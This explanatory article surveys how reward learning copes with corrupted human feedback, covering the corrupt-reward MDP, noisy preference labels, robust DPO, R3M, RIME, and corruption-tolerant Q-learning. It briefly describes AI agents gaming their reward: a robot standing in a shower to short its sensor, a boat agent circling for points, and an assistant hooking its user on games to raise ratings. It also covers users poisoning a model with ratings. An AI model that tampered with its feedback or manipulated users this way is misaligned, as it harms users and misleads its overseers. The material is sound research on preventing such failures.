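# Should an agent treat a corrupted observation of human preference as evidence or as noise?

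## What a corrupted observation of preference is

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) infers what people want from the feedback they give it. The feedback can be a score, a choice between two answers or a demonstration. Developers use reward learning for goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a clean house or a helpful reply. Large language models get much of their manner from one form of it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which raters compare answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Reward learning assumes that the feedback is right, or right often enough. Researchers have proposed quite different remedies for wrong feedback, partly because they have different kinds of error in mind.

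Suppose a personal assistant handles a user's messages and errands and learns from satisfaction ratings of one to five. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) builds its account of the problem around a similar assistant. Suppose also that four things go wrong in one week. The user presses 1 when they meant to press 4. The user gives a 5 to a fluent but false answer. A stranger gets into the account and gives a 5 to a harmful suggestion. And the user gives a string of 5s to a game that the assistant recommended and the user can no longer stop playing. The log holds only numbers, so a mistaken 5 looks the same as an accurate one.

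Real chat logs are no easier to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that training on the complaints and corrections people type to a chatbot raised scores on MTBench, a test of conversation, but not on a harder benchmark.

### True reward, observed reward and the corruption function

Most formal work on the subject starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. Each state brings a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much as it can. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added one ingredient to this model. Their corrupt-reward MDP (CRMDP) is a tuple ⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, R, C⟩, where

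- S and A are finite sets of states and actions, and 𝓡 is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1;
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s;
- R(s) is the true reward, how good state s is by the person's own preferences;
- C is the corruption function, which takes a state and a true reward and returns the reward that the agent sees.

The observed reward is then R̂(s) = C_s(R(s)). The agent sees R̂, its designers care about R, and the agent starts out knowing neither R nor C.

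Everitt and colleagues give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, the observed reward C(r) is 1 for every true reward r. In the kitchen the sensor works, so C(r) = r. Suppose a clean kitchen has a true reward of 0.8 and the shower has a true reward of 0. The robot observes 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, so a learner that trusts those readings stays in the shower permanently. Everitt and colleagues measure the damage as regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the true reward from the start. If the kitchen is the best place to be, the robot's regret grows by 0.8 with every step it spends in the shower.

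The definition doesn't require a broken part. In a boat-racing game, another of their examples, an agent got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. The sensors worked but the scoring rule was bad, and C describes corruption from a bad scoring rule as well as from faulty sensors.

C, as defined so far, always returns the same observation for the same state and true reward, but accidental errors such as a slipped thumb vary. *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore treats the corrupted reward as a random variable, with a probability for each value the agent might see. Kumar and colleagues extend the model to supervisor feedback. In their corrupt-feedback MDP, the agent can query a supervisor, who can reply with a rating, a demonstration or advice, and the corruption function acts on the reply.

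Kumar and colleagues also have to say whose judgement counts as true when the agent can change the person judging. For the assistant, they choose the user's satisfaction according to "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". By that standard, the 5s for the addictive game are corrupt even though the user sincerely means them. If the standard were the user's present feelings, the same 5s would be accurate.

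### Preference labels

People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one. A preference label records which of two options a person preferred. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip showed better behaviour. To turn such labels into rewards they used the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice a logistic function of the difference in reward:

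P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the option with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins. To fit the model, an algorithm searches for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. Only differences between rewards matter, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any prediction.

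The model already predicts that some labels will favor the worse option, 27% of them when the rewards differ by 1, but it doesn't account for carelessness. When the rewards differ by 10, it predicts one such label in about 22,000, and a tired contractor answering every three to five seconds will make mistakes more often than that. A single mistake on an obvious comparison would then shift the fitted rewards a lot. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. Half of those random answers are correct by chance, so the assumption is equivalent to a 5% flip rate ε, the probability that a label is reversed at random.

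### Target, evidence or measurement

An agent can use an observed reward in three ways, and the shower separates them fairly cleanly.

The agent can treat the observed reward R̂ as its target, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. It then looks for whatever makes R̂ large, so if it observes a reward of 1 in the shower, it has a reason to stand there.

An agent can treat the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, R. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent the CR agent. It holds beliefs over possible worlds, each with its own true reward and corruption function, and picks the behaviour with the highest expected true reward. If it believes that water shorts out sensors, a reading of 1 in the shower barely changes its estimate of the true reward there, while a reading of 0.8 in the kitchen is informative. The agent relies on that belief for protection. Everitt and colleagues show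 that without some way to learn which states are corrupt, the CR agent can do as badly as an agent that simply maximises the observed reward.

The agent can instead treat the number as a noisy measurement, averaging repeated readings or discarding outliers before maximising the result. This fails completely in the shower example, because a thousand readings of 1 still average to 1 and none of them is an outlier.

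The boundary between evidence and measurement is not sharp. A statistician would call cleaning a form of inference with a very simple model of the errors, typically one in which they are unrelated to what the agent is doing. Whether that model is good enough depends on where the errors come from.

### Four causes

Random error has no direction, so the slipped thumb could as easily have landed on 5. Such slips are hard to count in real preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of noisy labels in public datasets at from 1.4% to 48%. A figure near 50% is hard to accept as a plain error rate, because disagreement about a matter of taste looks the same in the data as pressing the wrong button.

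Systematic error biases ratings in one direction. Raters tend to mistake longer answers for more helpful ones and to prefer fluent answers that are wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists both as common faults in preference data. Inconsistent answers can also be biased in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human ratings. The majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had added only random error, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged. The result does not establish which group was right, since people who answer inconsistently may also hold different values.

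An outside attacker chooses to corrupt the observations that will mislead the learner most. Security specialists call this data poisoning, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) include the term in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of attacks they compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Data poisoning can require little access. In the experiments of *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), users who could only write prompts and rate replies changed a language model's behaviour with just hundreds of examples, and the effect survived when other users' honest ratings diluted theirs.

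The last cause is tampering, in which the agent's own actions corrupt its feedback. In the assistant example, getting a user hooked on games raises ratings by making the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy. Nobody has to intend this, because the learning algorithm reinforces whatever raised the ratings. Unlike slips, biases and attackers, which exist whether or not the agent learns anything, tampering can become more frequent as the agent gets better at earning reward. The causes also overlap. The shower robot's reward is corrupted both because its builder wired it wrongly and because the robot walks into the shower.

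### What averaging removes

We can model a rating as the true value plus a constant bias b and random noise with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If the noise is independent across ratings, the noise in the average of n ratings has standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.1 after a hundred ratings and 0.01 after ten thousand, but the bias remains b. An agent with ten thousand ratings that share a bias of 0.3 will therefore be very confident in an estimate that is off by about 0.3.

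Preference labels behave similarly, except that random flips make a preference look weaker than it is. If 90% of people prefer A and 10% of labels flip at random, the recorded share for A is 82%. Collecting more labels will not bring the share back to 90%, but enough labels will still identify A as the preferred option as long as the flip rate ε is below one half.

A directional shift can change the ranking itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what would happen if distressing working conditions pushed raters towards one type of answer. Say that 20% of labels come from raters under strain and that strain raises their chance of choosing that type by 15 percentage points. A pair of answers that should split 50–50 then splits 53–47, and the fitted difference in reward moves by 0.12. That is trivial for one pair, but if it recurs across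 a class of prompts, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 3.3. The numbers are illustrative, and the effect is a hypothesis that nobody has measured in a deployed system, but the arithmetic holds for any bias of that size.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also calculate the effect of correlated mistakes among raters who share an employer. In clusters of 200 with a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation does not shift the average, but it can make an estimate from a large dataset much less precise than the dataset's size suggests.

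Bias hurts only when it favours some options over others. If every rating is one point too high, the error cancels when two options are compared. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this on reward models, the networks that learn to predict human preferences. A systematic shift in the ratings barely changed the models' accuracy, but random labels lowered it. Accuracy on the test set RewardBench was 80% with a quarter of the labels random and 53% with all of them random, while guessing would score 50%.

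### Ten reports about two options

The simplest example of the problem has two options, A and B, and a person who wants exactly one of them. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the person wants A and one half that they want B. It then receives reports, each of which independently names the right option with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε. The agent knows ε.

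After a single report for A, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | report for A) = ½(1 − ε) / [½(1 − ε) + ½ε] = 1 − ε

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the preferred option, and each report of the preference is independently wrong with probability ε. If ε = 0.3, one report for A makes the probability of A 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Each further report for A multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε, and each report for B divides them by the same factor. If seven reports name A and three name B, the three for B cancel three of those for A. The remaining four put the odds on A at (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. MacKay uses this calculation in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* to recover bits from a faulty disk drive.

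The odds depend only on the difference between the counts, so 504 reports against 500 would also give 30 to 1. An agent that saw such a split should start to doubt that ε is 0.3.

A flip rate of ε introduces H(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε)) bits of uncertainty. Settling an even choice between two options takes one bit, so a first report supplies 1 − H(ε) bits on average. MacKay (2003) gives the same formula for the capacity of the faulty disk drive, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

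| Flip rate ε | Probability of A after one report for A | Odds on A after seven reports for A, three for B | Information in one report (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6,561 to 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | about 30 to 1 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | about 1 to 30 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 to 6,561 | 0.53 |

The table is symmetric around 0.5. A source that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten, provided the agent knows which it has, because it can reverse each report from the first source. A source that is right half the time is useless. Whether a corrupted observation is evidence or noise therefore depends on both how often the source is wrong and what the agent knows about the corruption.

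The same ten reports can favour B if the errors are distributed differently. If A is the longer answer and raters lean towards length, they might name A 90% of the time when A is better and 50% of the time when B is better. Averaged over the two cases, 30% of reports are still wrong. But a report for A now multiplies the odds that A is better by only 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, while a report for B divides them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Seven reports for A and three for B give 1.8⁷/5³, about 0.49, so the odds are now about 2 to 1 in favour of B. An agent that knew only the overall error rate would instead be 97% sure that A is better.

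Ignorance of the corruption can also make the reports useless as evidence. Suppose errors are again symmetric, and the agent thinks ε is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Seven reports for A are then just as likely if the human prefers A and ε is 0.3 as if the human prefers B and ε is 0.7, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. They would still be 1 to 1 after seven hundred reports for A and three hundred for B. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that no agent can be sure of doing well if the corruption function could be anything.

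## The case for noise: correcting or filtering random errors

A learner can correct statistically for wrong labels if it knows how often they occur, even if it doesn't know which labels are wrong or why. A rater may have slipped, lost interest or misread the question. If all such causes together reverse a label with the same probability for every pair of answers, then one number, the flip rate ε, describes their effect. A learner that knows ε can recover from noisy labels what it would have learned from clean ones, as long as ε is below one half.

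Random flips weaken a preference without reversing it, but they still affect training, which also depends on how strong each preference is. At a flip rate of 20%, a 90% preference for A is recorded as 74%, and the gap in reward that the Bradley–Terry model fits falls from 2.2 to 1.05. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, so a majority vote can't correct a mistake. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which 10 percentage points more flips could cut 30 points from a language model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answers.

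Correcting for a known error rate comes from classification, where a program learns from labelled examples to sort items into classes. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies yes-or-no labels that are sometimes flipped at random. Preference labels are also yes-or-no, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the same noise model to training language models.

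### A loss that is right on average

Ordinary RLHF has two stages. Developers fit a reward model to the preference labels, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labels directly. It takes an answer's reward to be β times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began, where β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The difference in reward between answers A and B, called the margin, is

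m = β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))

where π stands for the model's present probabilities and π₀ for its starting ones. By the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e^−m). The loss for the label "A over B" is minus the logarithm of that probability, and training lowers the loss by raising the margin. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.127 for "A over B" and 2.127 for "B over A".

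Now suppose that chance reverses each label with probability ε. Write L for the loss on the true order and L′ for the loss on the opposite order. The learner can compute both numbers but can't tell which is which, because it sees only the observed order. So let it give a weight a to the loss on the observed order and a weight b to the loss on the reversed order. With probability 1 − ε the label is right and the total is aL + bL′. With probability ε the label is wrong and the total is aL′ + bL. On average, the learner gets

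[a(1 − ε) + bε] L + [b(1 − ε) + aε] L′

This equals the clean loss L if the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is the robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues:

L_robust = [(1 − ε) · L(observed order) − ε · L(reversed order)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2 and a margin of 2 in favour of the truly better answer, a correct label has a robust loss of −0.540 and a flipped one has a robust loss of 2.794. Their average, weighted by how often each kind of label occurs, is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 ≈ 0.127, which is the clean loss. The method exaggerates the effect of every label, right or wrong, so that the errors cancel over many labels, but it does not repair any individual label. The derivation does not depend on the form of L, so the same correction works for reward models and other preference losses.

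### Label smoothing has the opposite sign

A better-known remedy, label smoothing, adds the second term instead of subtracting it:

L_smooth = (1 − ε) · L(observed order) + ε · L(reversed order)

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, smooths preference labels to keep the model from becoming too sure of them. With ε = 0.2, a label stops raising the model's probability for the observed order once that probability reaches 80%. Robust DPO gives the flipped-label term the opposite sign, which strengthens each label's effect. At 80%, the loss gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.2 under plain DPO and 0.53 under robust DPO.

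The two losses also lead to different estimates. If 90% of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels flip, 74% of the recorded labels favour A. Robust DPO corrects the estimate back to 90%, while smoothing lowers it to 64%, because adding the reversed loss with weight 0.2 is equivalent to flipping another fifth of the labels. Smoothing may still help a model that would otherwise memorise its training data, including the mistakes.

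Some papers confuse label smoothing with the robust DPO loss. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, print the robust DPO loss with a plus sign, which turns it into label smoothing. *When Human Preferences Flip* gives "label smoothing" as another name for robust losses in general. By contrast, *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives the smoothed loss, notes that it is biased, and then turns to the unbiased loss.

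### What the correction costs

If labels are flipped with probability ε, the difference between the recorded shares for A and B shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The correction divides by this factor, which restores the difference but also magnifies the sampling error. For a simplified class of models and training data with good coverage, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound, proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), on how far the trained model falls short of the best one. Since error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, the number needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

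| Flip rate ε | Error bound, relative to clean labels | Labels needed, relative to clean labels | Recorded share for A if 90% prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.8 | 74% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 66% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 | 58% |

The correction is cheap at a flip rate of 10%, but at 40% a developer needs 25 times as many labels and might do better to pay for more careful raters.

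The correction also needs the right flip rate ε. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, simulate label errors with the formula behind the last column, in which the recorded share is q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε and q is the true share. Solving for q gives (recorded share − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If the true share is 90% and the true flip rate is 0.2, the recorded share is 74%. A learner that assumes ε = 0.1 estimates the true share at 80%. One that assumes ε = 0.3 estimates it at 110%, which is impossible. In training, that learner's margin on the pair would grow without limit.

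The learner can't detect the mistake from the labels for one pair. A recorded share of 74% could come from a true share of 90% with 20% of labels flipped, 80% with 10% flipped, or 74% with none flipped. Pairs on which everyone agrees would help, since their recorded share would be 1 − ε, the highest possible, but the learner would have to know in advance which pairs those are. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that ε is known. In practice, they suggest tuning it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels.

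Their main experiment tests the method under ideal conditions. GPT-2 Large, a small language model, was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers used 10,000 training pairs, all with a clear winner, and flipped each label at random with probability 0.4. They gave the learner the exact flip rate. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward was 0.88 for plain DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 for robust DPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels. When the researchers trained a separate reward model instead, label smoothing raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust loss raised it to 0.94.

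They then tested robust DPO on real comparisons of chatbot replies from the AI company Anthropic, where the flip rate is unknown. Of the four values they tried, ε = 0.1 worked best. With the larger model, Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, against 46% for plain DPO and 39% for smoothing. The advantage over plain DPO is modest, as one would expect if few labels are wrong.

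### Picking out suspect labels

Robust DPO corrects every label by the same rule. But after thousands of comparisons, a learner can roughly identify which labels look odd, and it can use that information without being given ε.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each label its own error term. In their method, R3M, the probability of the i-th recorded label is

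1 / (1 + e^−(m + δᵢ))

where m is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. A large δᵢ explains away a label that contradicts the rewards. If these terms were free, they could explain away every label, so the learner adds a penalty of λ|δᵢ| to the loss for each one. It then alternates between updating the error terms and updating the rewards.

The best δᵢ is zero if the model already gives the recorded label a probability above 1 − λ. Otherwise, it is the value that raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ. Suppose λ is 0.3 and the model gives a label a 5% chance. An error term of 3.8 raises that to 70%, which reduces the size of the label's gradient with respect to the reward difference from 0.95 to 0.3. R3M therefore lets implausible labels keep some influence but caps the gradient from any label at λ.

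The error terms can take any values up to a fixed size, so the method also allows for raters who mislabel on purpose. Bukharin and colleagues prove that, in problems with a finite number of situations and actions, R3M recovers the true rewards if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A steady flip rate of 10% doesn't meet that condition, because the number of wrong labels then grows in proportion to the dataset.

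The R3M experiments used three simulated robots and three kinds of simulated rater: one that erred mostly on close calls, one that paid too much attention to the end of each clip, and one that reversed the most obvious comparisons. Each robot's score was its return as a fraction of what it earned when trained on the true reward. R3M beat standard training in 26 of 27 settings, though often by less than the spread between runs. With the noisiest close-call rater, a hopping robot scored 0.65 under R3M and 0.36 under standard training. When the rater reversed the most obvious quarter of the comparisons, a running robot scored only 0.21 under R3M and 0.09 under standard training, so both methods essentially failed.

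On unaltered human data, adding R3M to DPO raised Llama-2-7B's win rate over its starting model from 60% to 64% in dialogue and from 58% to 62% in summarisation. R3M marked 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels as outliers. Those shares depend on λ, so they are at best a rough guide to how many labels were wrong.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removes most suspect labels. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that still has a high loss early in training is more likely to be wrong. RIME keeps the labels whose loss falls below a moving threshold and drops most of the rest. If the model gives a label a probability below one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on it. The threshold starts out lenient because a robot that is still learning keeps reaching situations that its reward model wasn't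 trained on, where correct labels can also have a high loss.

In one test, a simulated robot arm learned to press a button from labels, 30% of which had been flipped at random. The standard method that RIME builds on succeeded 22% of the time, label smoothing 28% and RIME 80%. On a hammering task the figures were 9%, 4% and 59%, with wide variation between runs. Filtering still needs more data when more labels are wrong. With 10,000 labels on the button task, RIME succeeded 99.9% of the time when 10% of the labels were flipped, but only 39% of the time when 30% were. Reaching 80% at the higher flip rate took 20,000 labels.

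Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels. Calling those disagreements errors assumes that the experts' function, rather than the students' judgment, was the correct measure of a good backflip.

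### From filtering to weighing

Dropping a label is a blunt response when the learner is only 70% sure that it is wrong. Bayes' rule gives a graded one. If the model assigns the recorded order a probability p, and labels flip at rate ε, the probability that the label is right is

w = (1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

If 20% of labels are flipped at random (ε = 0.2) and the model assigns each order of a pair a 50% chance, the recorded order is 80% likely to be right. That probability rises to 99% if the model assigned the recorded order a 95% chance, and falls to 17% if it assigned a 5% chance. The learner can then train on both orders, giving the recorded order a weight w equal to this probability and the reverse order a weight of 1 − w.

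RE-PO (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) belongs to this family. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) describes it as using a version of expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be right and refitting the model with those estimates as weights.

The formula for w applies Bayes' rule as in the example of the ten reports, except that the model's own prediction replaces the even starting odds. A learner that uses it treats the label as evidence, so a label that contradicts everything else the learner has seen counts for little. Christiano and colleagues already did this in their 2017 experiments. To allow for random answers, they built a 5% flip rate into the predicted probability of each label, and the gradient used to fit such a model contains exactly these weights at every training step.

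PLC-DPO adds the possibility that neither answer is better. For each pair, it compares the model's margin with a running average. A margin well above the average supports the recorded order, one well below it supports the reverse, and one close to it suggests a tie. The learner mixes three losses accordingly, one of which discourages a large margin in either direction. An untrained model's margin is a poor guide to whether a label is correct, so training begins as plain DPO and phases the corrections in.

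Cho and colleagues caution that these weights are not calibrated probabilities. When they flipped 5% of the labels, the average weight on "reversed" was 0.27, and when they flipped 30%, it was 0.47. The weight rises with the corruption but can't be used directly as an estimate of the flip rate.

The same researchers flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels in a training set for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. A separate reward model compared its answers to 80 prompts with those of a model trained with plain DPO on the unflipped labels. PLC-DPO won 67% of the comparisons at 5% flips and 62% at 30%, while RE-PO fell from 47% to 39%. PLC-DPO also won 67% with no added flips, which means much of its lead doesn't come from repairing them. The test was run only once, and a win rate over 80 prompts has a standard error of more than five percentage points. Chance may therefore explain why PLC-DPO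 did best, at 71%, with 20% of the labels flipped.

Tests with parts of the method removed are more informative about why it works. Averaged over four sets of prompts, the full method won 59% of comparisons against plain DPO. It won 52% when it could not reverse labels and 53% when it only gave doubtful labels less weight. Without the gradual start, it won 49%, slightly worse than plain DPO.

That last figure points to a weakness shared by R3M, RIME and the posterior methods. They judge each label by the predictions of a model trained on the same labels, so a model that goes wrong early can discount the labels that would have corrected it. Cho and colleagues checked for this with 20% of the labels flipped. Given a random flipped pair and a random unflipped pair, PLC-DPO assigns the flipped one the higher "reversed" weight 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The weights therefore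 help identify flipped labels, but a learner that relied on them would still make many mistakes.

### Errors that depend on the item

The obvious objection to a single flip rate is that people make more mistakes on long answers, technical questions and close calls. Suppose raters flip 5% of labels on easy pairs and 35% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, so that the average is 20%. If 90% of people really prefer the better answer in every pair, the recorded shares are 86% for easy pairs and 62% for hard ones. Correcting both with the correct average, ε = 0.2, gives 110% for the easy pairs and 70% for the hard ones, instead of 90% for both.

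An attacker who picks which labels to flip is the extreme case. The attacker might flip only 1% of all labels but every label on the one topic they care about, where correcting for a 1% flip rate would do almost nothing.

Xu and colleagues reply by giving each pair its own flip probability. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, predicts this probability from the lengths of the answers, the difference between those lengths, how improbable the text is under the model, and the size of the margin. Training alternates between this error model and the language model. If the estimated flip probability is 0.5, the label has no effect, and if it is higher, training can reverse the label.

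To test the method, they flipped labels using a formula based on the same kinds of feature. They let their error model use only length, so that it would not match the formula exactly. The table shows how often Pythia-1B, a small language model, ranked unflipped test pairs correctly after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
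|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68% | 59% | 52% |
| Label smoothing | 67% | 59% | 54% |
| Robust DPO | 70% | 62% | 48% |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73% | 70% | 71% |

Robust DPO matched clean training with 40% random flips, but its rankings were slightly less accurate than chance with 40% item-dependent flips. The model's written answers were less affected than its rankings. With 40% item-dependent flips, its win rate over the starting model was 64% with plain DPO, 58% with robust DPO and 70% with the flipping-aware method.

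These results show that a uniform correction can fail when errors depend on the item. They are weaker evidence that the flipping-aware method would work on real mistakes, because its designers also chose the features that caused the flips. Human errors may depend on things no one thought to measure, such as whether the rater knew the subject.

Other researchers avoid estimating flip probabilities. Sun and colleagues set a separate target margin for each pair, so that clear preferences influence training more than ambiguous ones. Kim and colleagues, who consider it unrealistic to assume that flip rates are known, let the preference probability for each pair vary within a range and train against the worst value in that range.

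Estimating a flip probability for every pair also makes the problem of the unknown ε harder. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the right preferences if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the estimated flip probabilities converge quickly if the preferences are accurate, but neither is accurate at the start of training. They therefore train the error model first, on what the language model has learned early on, and then alternate between training the two models. In one test, this raised accuracy from between 77% and 85% to at least 97%.

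Even with a good start, an error model based on length can count real disagreement as labelling error. If people really split 74 to 26 on pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, the model can fit that split as a 90% preference with a fifth of the labels flipped. Training on that estimate would push the language model towards a stronger preference than people have.

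## The case for worst-case caution: a bounded amount of corruption, placed by an adversary

A designer who doesn't know how errors arise may still know how many there could be. A company might know that at least 95% of its ratings came from staff it trusts, but have no idea what the other 5% contain. The worst-case approach allows for an adversary who could have changed up to a fraction η of the data, and assumes nothing about which observations changed or how. A method that works under this assumption also works against any accident that affects no more than η of the data, so the designer doesn't need to distinguish accidental errors from deliberate ones.

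### Two kinds of adversary

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the classic model, Huber contamination, in 1964. Observations are corrupted at random, each with probability η, and the adversary can choose any distribution Q for the corrupted ones. If genuine observations have distribution P, the learner sees draws from (1 − η)P + ηQ.

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes a harder case, strong contamination, in which the adversary inspects all n genuine observations and then replaces any ηn of them with arbitrary values. Huber's adversary acts without seeing the data and can only add false observations.

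The power to remove observations matters for preference labels. Suppose 53% of people prefer A. Random flips at a rate of 5% would leave A with 52.7% of the recorded labels. A Huber adversary with η = 5% who always votes for B would leave A with 0.95 × 53%, or 50.35%, which is still a majority. An adversary who can choose which 5% of labels to replace would change votes for A into votes for B and leave A with 48%. A recorded share of 48% is compatible with any true share from 43% to 53%, so the learner can't tell which option most people prefer, however many labels it has.

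*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that an adversary who sees the sample before corrupting it is no more powerful than one who must commit beforehand, up to polynomial factors in the sample size. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for deciding between two hypotheses. But polynomial factors can be large in practice, and *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds sharp differences between the two adversaries for testing a distribution's mean.

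### The error that more data can't remove

Numerical rewards are harder to protect than labels, because a single false reading can be arbitrarily large. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, with a reward k steps ahead discounted by a factor γᵏ. After each step the algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards

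r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the observed reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. If an attacker once sends a reward of a million, the error enters the table and spreads to the entries for every state that leads there.

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, add two safeguards to Q-learning. Their algorithm stores all the rewards it has seen for each state and action. It uses half of them to set a lower and an upper cutoff, then averages the rewards in the other half that fall between the cutoffs. This trimmed mean can still occasionally be far off, so the algorithm also replaces with zero any estimate outside a plausible range, which narrows as data accumulate. The result then replaces the reward r in the usual Q-learning update.

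They assume Huber contamination, with false rewards of any size. After T steps, the largest error in the table is of order

1/√T + √η

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from a finite sample, and it goes to zero. The second stays however long the agent learns. The size of the false rewards doesn't appear in the bound, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a billion instead of a million.

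Maity and Mitra also prove that no algorithm can avoid the √η term, by constructing two worlds with different true rewards in which the adversary makes the observations identical. In a simple example, an action in the first world always gives a reward of 0, but the adversary changes 1% of the readings to 10. In the second world, the action gives a reward of 10 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, and the adversary's readings follow the same distribution. The learner sees a 10 in 1% of readings in both worlds. The mean reward is 0 in the first world and 0.1 in the second, a difference of √η for η = 1%, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. If the agent can repeat the action forever and γ is 0.99, the two long-run values differ by 10.

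The example also shows that a rare but intense preference can produce the same data as an attack, so a designer might hesitate to discard outliers.

The square root comes from combining corruption with noisy genuine rewards. If every genuine reading for a state and action is the same number and η is below one half, the genuine readings will eventually form a majority, and the median of all readings will be exactly right. In a follow-up, *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), Maity and Mitra show that the lasting error in a mean is also smaller, proportional to η instead of √η, when the values lie in a known range. A fixed rating scale provides such a range. On a five-point scale, an attacker who controls 1% of ratings can move the average by at most 0.04 points.

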